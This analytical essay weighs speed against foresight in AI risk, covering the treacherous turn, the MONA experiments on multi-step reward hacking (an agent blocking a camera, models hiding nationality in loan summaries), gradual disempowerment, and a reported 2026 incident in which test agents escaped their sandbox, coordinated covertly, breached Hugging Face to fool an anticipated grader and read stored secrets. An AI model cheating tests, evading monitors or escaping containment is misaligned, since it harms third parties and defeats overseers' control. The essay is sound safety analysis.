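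None of this requires acting quickly. A hypothetical firm would go bankrupt if it lost $240,000, and its auditor checks the books every December. In one version, a faulty payroll program starts overpaying by $10,000 a month in January. The auditor finds the fault in December, when the firm has lost about $120,000, and someone repairs it.

In the other version, an embezzler takes $10,000 once a month. He knows when the auditor is coming, so each December he moves money from another of the firm's accounts to make the books balance, then moves it back in January. The auditor finds nothing, and after two years the firm is bankrupt. The embezzler took money no faster than the payroll program did, from the same firm with the same auditor.

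A defender of the strong version can correctly reply that the two cases had different response times, because an annual audit could stop the payroll fault within a year but could never stop an embezzler who was ready for it. But an analyst who knew only the rate of loss and the dates of the audits would estimate a warning time of 24 months and a response time of 12 months for both cases, and would be wrong about the embezzler. The strong version is therefore of little practical use here, because judging the embezzler's relative speed in advance requires first assessing how well he plans, including what he knows and what he would do about it.

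The right kind of oversight also depends on foresight, because surprise helps against someone who can prepare for an audit but is slightly harmful against a fault that can't. Suppose the auditor instead comes unannounced, with a one-in-twelve chance each month, and that any such visit exposes the embezzler. He then has only about a 12% chance of lasting two years. The payroll fault has the same chance of lasting that long, whereas the fixed audit was certain to find it.

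Concealment does not prove planning, because processes without foresight can also produce it. The virus that causes COVID-19 spreads before its carriers feel ill, and some moths have evolved wings that look like bark. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training an AI system against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria, because training rewards whatever behaviour the monitor misses.

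Selection usually produces concealment only after many failures. Birds had to eat many conspicuous moths before camouflage became common. If overseers record what they catch, they get plenty of warning that a blind process is getting better at evading them. An optimizer with foresight can evade them on its first attempt, as an embezzler can deceive an auditor on the first visit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme case, which he called the treacherous turn, in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system that wants something its developers don't want may realize, while it is still weak, that they would correct it or shut it down if they knew. So it cooperates, perhaps better as it becomes more intelligent, until it is too strong for them to stop. The first detectable sign comes after that, so the warning time is zero even if the system took ten years to become that strong. On this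 account, its good behaviour in the meantime would also be poor evidence of safety, since a safe system would have behaved the same way.

A treacherous turn requires a system to understand its overseers, prefer a later gain to an earlier one, and avoid giving itself away. If AI systems acquire these abilities gradually, some will presumably try to deceive people before they are good at it. In a mild example from *SWE-Marathon*, agents attempted to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks that auditors examined, and none of the attempts earned any reward. Such failures give people a chance to respond, if people take them seriously and don't just train the next system in a way that rewards better concealment.

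### Four combinations

We now compare slow and fast processes with and without foresight. "Slow" here means that the overseers would have time to stop the process if it did nothing to evade them.

| | Blind | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | The faulty payroll program | The embezzler |
| Fast | The Slammer worm | Vinge's captive |

Vinge argues that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thinks the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set her free, given some years of her own time. A year of her thinking takes about half a minute outside. She is both much faster than her masters and able to plan, so we can't tell from her escape which of the two matters more.

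It helps to split the chance of a catastrophe into two parts:

P(C) = p × u

Here p is the chance that the process reaches the harm if nobody interferes, and u is the chance that nobody stops it on the way. Foresight raises p when there are gaps to cross, and u when there are overseers to evade. The strong version holds only if foresight raises neither once we have estimated the warning and response times.

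That is roughly true when both are already close to 1. Slammer had an open path to nearly every vulnerable machine, and no human could have responded in 90 seconds. A worm that planned its route would have infected mostly the same machines in about the same ten minutes. It might have done something worse to them, but overseers would have been equally helpless against either worm. The claimed equivalence therefore holds best for fast processes that face no obstacles and gain something from each step.

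It fails for slow processes. The payroll program has a small u because the auditor catches it, while the embezzler has a u near 1. It can also fail for fast processes if something blocks them. Slammer could not have got around a network that had closed the one channel it used, whereas the captive would presumably have thought of another.

### How humans outran natural selection

People who think danger depends mainly on foresight often point to human history. Natural selection shaped humans, but in the last few thousand years they have changed the planet far faster than selection could change them. They now use contraception, which prevents the reproduction that selection favours, and selection has not had time to counteract it. Vinge attributes the speed of these changes to the human ability to simulate the world.

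The explanation in AI researcher Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) seems at first to favour speed, because it starts from how much faster brains learn than species evolve. Pope assumes, conservatively in his view, that a brain makes two updates a second. That is about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, but humans began to pass some of theirs on through culture. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survives each generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

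On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but learning suddenly became able to accumulate. That learning was done by brains that can also plan, so speed and foresight arrived together. The bacteria from the earlier calculation give a rough idea of what speed does alone. Their generations pass more than 500,000 times as quickly as ours, a bigger advantage than Pope attributes to culture. They have evolved resistance to our drugs but haven't developed anything like medicine. This isn't a fair test, since bacteria have small genomes and may have little to gain from being anything else, but it suggests that a faster blind search would not have produced the same result.

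Foresight alone doesn't seem to have been enough either. In Wolfgang Köhler's experiments in the 1910s, chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana, which takes some planning, but chimpanzees pass on very little of what they learn. Humans seem to have needed both foresight and the ability to pass on what they learned, but with only one such case, we can't tell how much each contributed.

Pope mainly argues against drawing conclusions about AI from this history. Some writers expect a "sharp left turn", in which training produces something inside an AI system that learns far faster than the training process does, as evolution did when it produced brains. Pope replies that this happened in evolution because every animal went through billions of steps of learning and nearly all of it was lost, so a species that found a way to keep some of it was bound to leap ahead.

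To repeat this, he says, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective didn't mention human values, give it billions of times as much optimization power as the outer training process, and then leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner and an outer loop, but in his example the inner loop used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop, and later work found that most of that computation was unnecessary.

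Pope thinks very rapid progress could come from AI systems that do AI research or seek out new data to learn from. He expects the jump to be smaller than the one from biological evolution to culture, partly because an AI system can't learn much about a new subject without collecting data from it, which takes time. He also expects that people will be able to experiment along the way and that most methods for controlling AI systems will keep working. He gives reasons for this last expectation but reports no tests of it, and he urges researchers to run some.

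Yudkowsky reads the same history differently in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argues that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so greater intelligence doesn't seem to get steeply harder to produce, though he admits in a footnote that this argument is "incredibly oversimplified". He adds that humans achieved everything they have without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, and an AI system might be able to do both.

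The two disagree about how suddenly AI could improve, which affects how much time overseers would have. Neither argument shows that foresight adds nothing at a given speed. If Pope is right, human evolution should be left out of the case for AI risk, including the part that rests on foresight.

### Limiting how far ahead a system learns to look

An experiment to test the strong version would hold speed constant and vary only foresight. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind came fairly close to this while looking for a way to prevent AI systems from learning harmful plans that their overseers would not recognize as harmful.

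Developers now deal with most reward hacking by patching, which means noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues list four assumptions behind this approach: the overseer can tell that something is wrong, the designers can find a repair that doesn't break the system, they can switch the system off and replace it, and they can do all this before the system does serious damage. Only the last assumption is about speed. A planner could prevent patching by hiding its bad behaviour or resisting shutdown, however much time the developers had.

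Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours whatever action leads to the highest total:

reward now + all expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second part with a judgement by the overseer:

reward now + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see beforehand why they are a good idea. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that will succeed ten steps later, because the later reward never counts toward the earlier action.

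MONA is aimed at what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, where getting the high reward takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. This is the same structure as the combination of k steps, where k is at least two.

In one of the three MONA experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, and earned reward if the program passed those tests. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that did little more than pass them. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, even though both models were scored the same way at each step.

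In the second experiment, a model assessed loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it, and then decide from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary. One of them praised a Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but expressed concern about the finances of an English applicant with identical figures. Models trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

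It is doubtful that the ordinary models learned to deceive the monitor, because concealment can apparently emerge without any pressure to conceal. In one run, the researchers got a sign wrong and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the nationality, probably because earlier training had made it reluctant to bring the subject up.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. In the data the researchers released for one version, the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA never blocked the camera and played as intended in 99.9% of games.

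Both agents made moves at the same rate under the same camera, so speed can't explain the difference. However, the agents in this version learned by trial and error, which is blind search in the sense used here. Their searches differed in whether they kept actions for their immediate results or for their results over the whole game. A blind process can evidently cross a small gap if it selects whole sequences of actions.

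In another version, which avoids the complication, the agent planned its moves from a complete model of the grid, and the researchers varied how many steps ahead it looked while holding everything else constant. With a short lookahead it pushed one box into the hole, and with a longer one it broke the rules by blocking the camera. Lookahead is foresight in the strict sense, so this is direct evidence against the strong version of the claim, although it comes from a toy world in which the worst outcome is an extra point.

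MONA has considerable limits, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. It does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that just contains the expected answers. For the same reason, it would not help against a harmful process in which every step brings an immediate benefit. Developers have to make the steps small enough that no single one could be disastrous, which may be hard with a very capable system. The system can also still learn to mislead the overseer about the action she is evaluating.

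Approval works only if it doesn't depend on outcomes. When the researchers based it on what happened after a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the model learned to pass the nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned. They also show that an agent with a shorter lookahead can sometimes score higher. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses one worth minus 91. So a short-sighted agent could in principle arrive at a harmful plan by chance, though they think this is much less likely than finding one by searching for it.

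MONA can also make a system worse at its job. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues regard MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow. They don't recommend it for present systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents, but MONA seems to have had little direct follow-up. An exception is *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which tests MONA with an imperfect overseer. The original camera agent received its approval from a perfect source. Heath replaced this source with simple statistical models trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended play or to hacking. Heath's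 best agent never blocked the camera, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original.

Heath trained his agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with around a million in the original experiment, and he ran most configurations only once. Longer training might teach these agents to do their job, or to cheat. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack its reward, so his result doesn't yet show that an imperfect overseer can stop a competent agent from doing so.

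## Slow processes that oversight fails to stop

The embezzler in the earlier example took only $10,000 a month, and he succeeded because he could plan around the auditor. Other slow processes do damage without any plan, because their overseers are even slower. Wiener imagines a bottle factory whose owner programs the machines for maximum productivity, and they keep making bottles that nobody will buy. The unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

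This factory can bankrupt its owner even if it runs slowly. Suppose he can afford four months of unsold bottles, and his accounts take six months to reach him. He runs out of money two months before he sees them. If the machines ran at half the speed, his money would last eight months and the accounts would arrive in time. A clerk who counted the bottles in the warehouse every Friday would also save him, without reducing production.

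A real oversight loop can take far longer than six months, and for reasons that a weekly count would not fix.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. American drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after making the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

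The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales the following May, and the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed it. A government committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further studies as use spread. Sales resumed in 1926. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, produced most of the research for the next four decades, in a laboratory funded largely by industry.

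| Year | Event | Years since the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Five workers die in New Jersey | 0 |
| 1925 | The Surgeon General holds a conference | 1 |
| 1965 | Geochemist Clair Patterson reports that Americans carry about 100 times the natural amount of lead | 41 |
| 1973 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) orders gradual reductions | 49 |
| About 1980 | Most researchers agree that everyday exposure harms children | 56 |
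| 1986 | A limit 91% below the previous one takes effect | 62 |
| 1996 | The United States bans leaded petrol for road vehicles | 72 |
| 2021 | Algeria becomes the last country to stop selling it for cars | 97 |

If the 1986 limit counts as the effective action, the response took 62 years. People noticed a problem almost at once, and getting from agreement to the strict limit took about six years. They spent most of the other 55 years disagreeing about what the signs meant.

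Some of that disagreement was honest. Losing a few points of IQ is hard to detect in one child, and researchers had no unexposed children to compare with. Kehoe believed the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural, though Patterson's measurements contradicted this. But a few years of using less lead produced evidence that settled more of the disagreement than the previous forty years of waiting had. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins them. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37%, in step with sales of leaded petrol.

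General Motors, which owned half of Ethyl until 1962, had also changed its position. By 1970 it expected to need catalytic converters to meet pollution limits, so it asked for unleaded petrol. A powerful company had stopped gaining from lead, although the lead was spreading no more slowly than before.

Lead damages a developing brain permanently, so for each child the harm became irreversible within a few years of birth. Oversight failed to protect several generations of children, although it did work in time to prevent anything worse for the country.

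### Four ways an oversight loop can fail

The owner of the bottle factory fails because he doesn't notice the problem. More time helps him a lot, since the bottles pile up until somebody notices them. But a slow process can also be harder to notice than a fast one, because each year looks much like the last.

People can also notice the same signs and disagree about what they mean, as they did about lead. More time helps resolve such disagreements if somebody uses it to collect evidence, but hardly anyone outside Kehoe's laboratory did so for lead between 1926 and 1965.

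In other cases, nobody has the power to act. The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline in 1925, but he had no authority to ban it. Greenhouse gases are a harder case, because no government controls the world's emissions, and a country that cuts its own pays the full cost while other countries get most of the benefit. By 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment, scientists broadly agreed that emissions would warm the planet. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than half. Governments can use extra time to create an authority with the power to act, but having the time doesn't ensure that they will.

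Finally, the people with power may gain from not acting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. Delay can make this worse, because each year's profits pay for the next year's lobbying.

If Americans had bought cars half as fast after 1926, each child would have breathed in less lead. But Kehoe would still have dominated the research, and Ethyl would still have made money. Slowing a process mainly helps overseers who are trying to understand or stop it.

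### Slow failures involving AI

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a more gradual AI catastrophe than the sudden takeover in many accounts. Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. For instance, a police force might use machine learning to reduce the number of reported crimes rather than the number of crimes.

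At first people would notice such problems and correct the measure. As the systems became more complicated, people would no longer be able to find the corrections by reasoning alone, so they would search for them by trial and error too, and judge them by some other easily measured result. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

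The other half of his post describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well while that serves them. A war or another shock then sets off a chain of failures that people can't recover from. That ending is fast and depends on something like foresight, so only the whimper scenario tests whether a slow, mostly blind process could be catastrophic.

Kulveit and colleagues develop the slow possibility at much greater length. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need human labour and thought. Wages and salaries have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI can do nearly all the work, companies lose a reason to pay people, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits lose a reason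 to listen to them. The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

Humans can slowly lose control to AI systems even if none of those systems seeks power and each does what its user asks. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that don't. Nobody plans this outcome, even though everyone involved may be planning ahead.

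People might not notice for a while that they were losing influence, because GDP could grow rapidly at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose new measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The greater difficulty is that people would be losing the power they needed to respond, so the longer they waited, the longer a response would take.

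Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society could reverse the process in five years if it started today, that each year of delay adds two years to the job, and that the point of no return is 30 years away. If it starts after t years, it needs

t + 5 + 2t ≤ 30

so it has to start within about eight years. If the job always took five years, it could wait 25. A long warning time is therefore less reassuring when the process weakens its overseers.

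However, *Gradual Disempowerment* is only partly a case of slow danger. "Gradual" refers to how AI improves and how people lose influence, but several steps in the argument depend on speed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast and complex for people to oversee closely, and they worry that AI could change culture faster than societies learn to resist harmful ideas.

### Would people use the time?

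*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people would still own most of the capital after their wages disappeared, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Its author thinks a few humans would probably end up with most of the power, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they don't do what people want. He sees little reason why a few dozen political and business leaders would let themselves lose control when reliable AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power to aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

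His objection about timing matters most for the speed argument. He says that if a risk is gradual, people will have a chance to understand it as it develops and respond much better than they could today, perhaps with help from AI. He concludes that most of the work can wait.

One of the paper's authors answers similar objections in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. People tell him that the state will redistribute income if workers lose their economic power, and that democratic culture will keep the state accountable. He says each objection is reasonable by itself, but the economy, the state and culture would all be losing their need for humans at the same time. He also doubts that future AI will solve the problem, because a company or government will probably build that AI, and by then weaker AI systems will have changed the institution's goals.

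The history of lead partly supports him, since several decades of warnings did little good while the main researchers worked for the seller. But it also supports his critic, because people eventually fixed the problem, before it threatened society as a whole. They could do so because they still had their votes and courts, and the dispute is largely about whether people would keep those with AI.

The critic also tries to build the strongest case for the paper's conclusion. In his scenario, people adopt beliefs that justify whatever is profitable, AI companies stop offering systems that give true but unwelcome answers, and leaders distrust each other too much to make a deal. He finds this more convincing than he expected, though still unlikely on the scale the paper describes. Almost none of the scenario depends on how fast the AI systems act.

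Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the resistance that would slow the process down. Examples of such resistance include English textile workers smashing power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers striking in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

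People who resist a process have noticed it, but they may still be unable to stop it. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments with advanced AI could suppress unrest before it had any effect. The differences between countries seem the better objection, because a country that kept people in charge, if it could withstand the competition, would at least show the others that it was possible.

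Another objection is that losing power might not be a harm. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett points out that aristocrats lost influence through the industrial revolution, and that people don't generally regard this as bad. The comparison is less comforting for humans, who would be in the aristocrats' position. Whether he is right depends on what one thinks of the AI systems that would take over, not on how fast the transition happens.

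### Are corporations manageable because they are slow?

Grace tests the usual case for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". A goal such as maximizing revenue can be useful for a while before it harms society, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals people want it to have. By the same argument, corporations would take control of the future from humans. People don't usually think that corporations could end humanity, so anyone making the case for AI risk has to identify a relevant difference between corporations and AI systems.

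She suggests that corporations, besides being restrained by their human staff, may not be smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She doesn't list slowness as a reason, but elsewhere in the essay she says people would have a better chance of controlling a slow-moving AI power grab.

Corporations may stay under control because they are slow. A corporation may need years to build a factory, and courts and regulators work at a similar pace. But corporations are slow largely because they consist of humans, so we can't tell from ordinary companies whether their slowness or their human makeup keeps them under control. Two unusual companies suggest that speed isn't the whole explanation. Knight Capital's trading system malfunctioned at machine speed, but the company could lose little except its own money. Ethyl moved slowly, yet it sold its leaded gasoline additive for half a century before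 regulators seriously restricted it.

Kulveit and colleagues would say that people keep corporations in check because corporations need workers and customers. Their example of rentier states roughly tests this. A government funded by oil revenue presumably makes decisions no faster than one funded by income tax, yet by their account it is less answerable to its citizens. This is weak evidence, since oil states differ from others in many ways, and Norway has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a corporation run by AI could be harder to control than today's corporations without being any faster.

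### When "too slow" covers everything

A defender of the speed argument can reply that it concerns speed relative to oversight and that, as Wiener saw, either the process or its oversight can be slow. Lead harmed a child within a few years, while the American oversight loop took 62 years, so by that measure the process was faster than its oversight.

This works well for the bottle factory, where anyone could have compared four months with six in advance. For lead, it depends on how much of the 62 years was spent removing it. In March 1985, the EPA told refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1, effective the following January. Refiners had by then been making unleaded petrol for a decade, so the change would have taken longer in 1926. It might have taken several years, but it would not have taken sixty, and for most of that time nobody was trying to remove the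 lead.

If response time includes years when overseers weren't trying to act, it must also include time lost to inaction for any other reason. Overseers who never act, such as an auditor bribed to do nothing, would then count as too slow, because their response time is infinite, which is longer than any warning time. The claim that catastrophe happens when oversight is too slow would mean only that catastrophe happens when nobody prevents it, which is true by definition and doesn't help predict one.

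Defenders of the view that danger depends on speed relative to oversight could make it testable by counting only the time overseers would need if they wanted to stop the process. Lead is then evidence against the view, because willing overseers could have spared most of the children who grew up with leaded petrol. Defenders could instead estimate the response time from similar cases. If governments have usually taken decades to act against profitable products that do harm slowly, an analyst can predict that they will take decades to act against the next one, and this prediction could prove wrong.

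But to decide which cases are similar, the analyst has to ask who profits, who has the authority to act and what each of them is likely to do. In the case of lead, that includes considering the foresight of Ethyl's managers. They paid for research and took the EPA to court over its first limits, so they caused part of the delay in the response.

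## How quickly AI agents acted and how quickly people noticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands on a computer, but nobody had told these ones to attack Hugging Face. Both companies have published when many of the events happened, so we can estimate how much of the trouble came from the agents' speed and how much from people missing or misreading the signs.

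The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each had to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account, which describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test.

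### A weekend at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They first obtained internal Hugging Face data a little over three days later, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC that day. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access to several groups of machines. By the end, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

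11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. The agents' last action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. About 58 hours passed between the agents' first access to internal data and that last action, slightly less than Schwartau's 64 hours for an alert sent at the end of a Friday.

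Hugging Face had a system monitoring for intruders over the weekend, and it used AI to pick out suspicious signals. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so presumably some had taken longer before.

The agents took roughly 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute. A dozen people could match that average if each ran a command about every four minutes, but they would find it harder to keep up through four nights. Most of the activity fell on a single day, when the agents must have averaged at least six actions a minute. Human criminals can also move quickly once inside a network. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI hired to help with its investigation, reported in 2025 that criminals took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first computer they controlled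 to another. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the agents used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy.

Hugging Face's response was only part of the reason the attack ended. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that many of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on Sunday. All eleven agents they ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. They suspect that some outside process shut the agents down, but they don't know what it was. The agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's servers for only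 about nine hours, and the attack shrank sharply afterwards. If those agents had kept going until Monday, Hugging Face would probably have lost more.

### The warnings OpenAI had

The alert that led OpenAI to stop its agents came at 12:03 on 19 July, eight days after they first took data from Hugging Face and almost six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The two companies did not realise until 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident. They made the connection because credentials OpenAI found among its agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

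OpenAI had received warnings well before the break-in. On 26 May, agents in other runs got onto the internet, and around the same time an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a shared server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' traffic crashed that server. Responders discovered on 5 July that agents had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline the same day. They fixed the weakness they had found and started a rebuilt server. But the incident managers did not grasp the significance of the agents communicating with each other. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

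If the alert of 27 June counts as the first detectable sign, the warning time for the break-in was 14 days and OpenAI's response time was 22 days. If the count starts on 26 May, these times were about 46 and 54 days. Staff can switch off a test in far less than two weeks, so the agents' speed is a poor explanation for this delay. A human intruder working at an ordinary pace would also have had time to break into Hugging Face.

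The delay looks more like the disagreement over leaded petrol, but over a few weeks. People saw the signs but did not agree, or did not realise, that they were serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more harshly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. However, the agents' job was to attack software, so odd network traffic from them may not have looked alarming to the on-call staff.

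Some responses were quick. OpenAI took the server offline the day it discovered the problem, but its repair closed only one route to the internet, and the agents soon had another. The response time had therefore not ended, just as it had not when the apprentice broke the broom.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has introduced since then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, and if staff had taken as long to begin stopping the runs as they did on 19 July, they would have begun at least 18 hours before the break-in. Someone would still have had to decide to stop the runs, which nobody did on 27 June.

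Slower agents would have helped Hugging Face more than OpenAI. At a tenth of the speed, the 58-hour intrusion would have lasted 24 days, including about three working weeks in which people at Hugging Face might have noticed it. The agents' own activity set off OpenAI's alerts, so slower agents would have set them off later. They might not have crashed the shared server at all, and it was the crash that led responders to discover that agents controlled it. Speed can therefore make a process easier to notice as well as harder to stop. Comparing warning time with response time accounts for this only if we adjust both for speed.

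### The afternoon of 19 July

The agents' speed mattered much more after OpenAI received the 19 July alert about unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents were by then attacking as well.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises the alert | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool | 2 h 40 min |
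| 15:59 | Agents control the machine underneath their environment | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the test problems in the intended way | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 h 34 min |

If the harm is the loss of the secrets, OpenAI had two hours and forty minutes after the alert to prevent it but needed more than twice that long, even though it had noticed the problem and was working on it. If the agents had worked at half the speed, the secrets would still have been lost 14 minutes before responders started. At a third of the speed, responders would have started in time, assuming the alert still came when it did.

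This is the clearest example from the incident of agents acting faster than the people trying to respond. But skilled human intruders might have done the same in an afternoon. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data.

### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues read some of the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do, and used AI to analyse many more. About 1,200 agents found the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Scharre had worried about identical weapons failing together. These agents were mostly copies of one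 model, and they also shared discoveries with each other.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within four hours, they had a general way to produce the correct answer for any task in the test, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

The agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a grader to check the record of how each agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent the next several days working out how to fool the check they expected, and many attacked Hugging Face partly to learn more about it.

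The investigators had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
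| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI's report gives more weight to the second motive and describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because the same records might contain both solutions and information about the grader, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

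The agents' foresight made the outcome worse in this case. A program that simply submitted the first correct answer it found would have scored full marks and stopped without involving Hugging Face. The agents rejected that option because they predicted that a grader would catch them, so they planned around the grader. No such grader was there, but they had too little information to know that. Agents that predicted more accurately would also have stopped at the first correct answer.

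The agents' plans were often ambitious. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some went to recruiters, who looked for agents with little working time left and persuaded them to run experiments. The experiments could ruin an agent's chance of passing its own test, but they gave the other agents useful information. A process that kept only what improved an individual agent's score would hardly have produced such sacrifices during the test.

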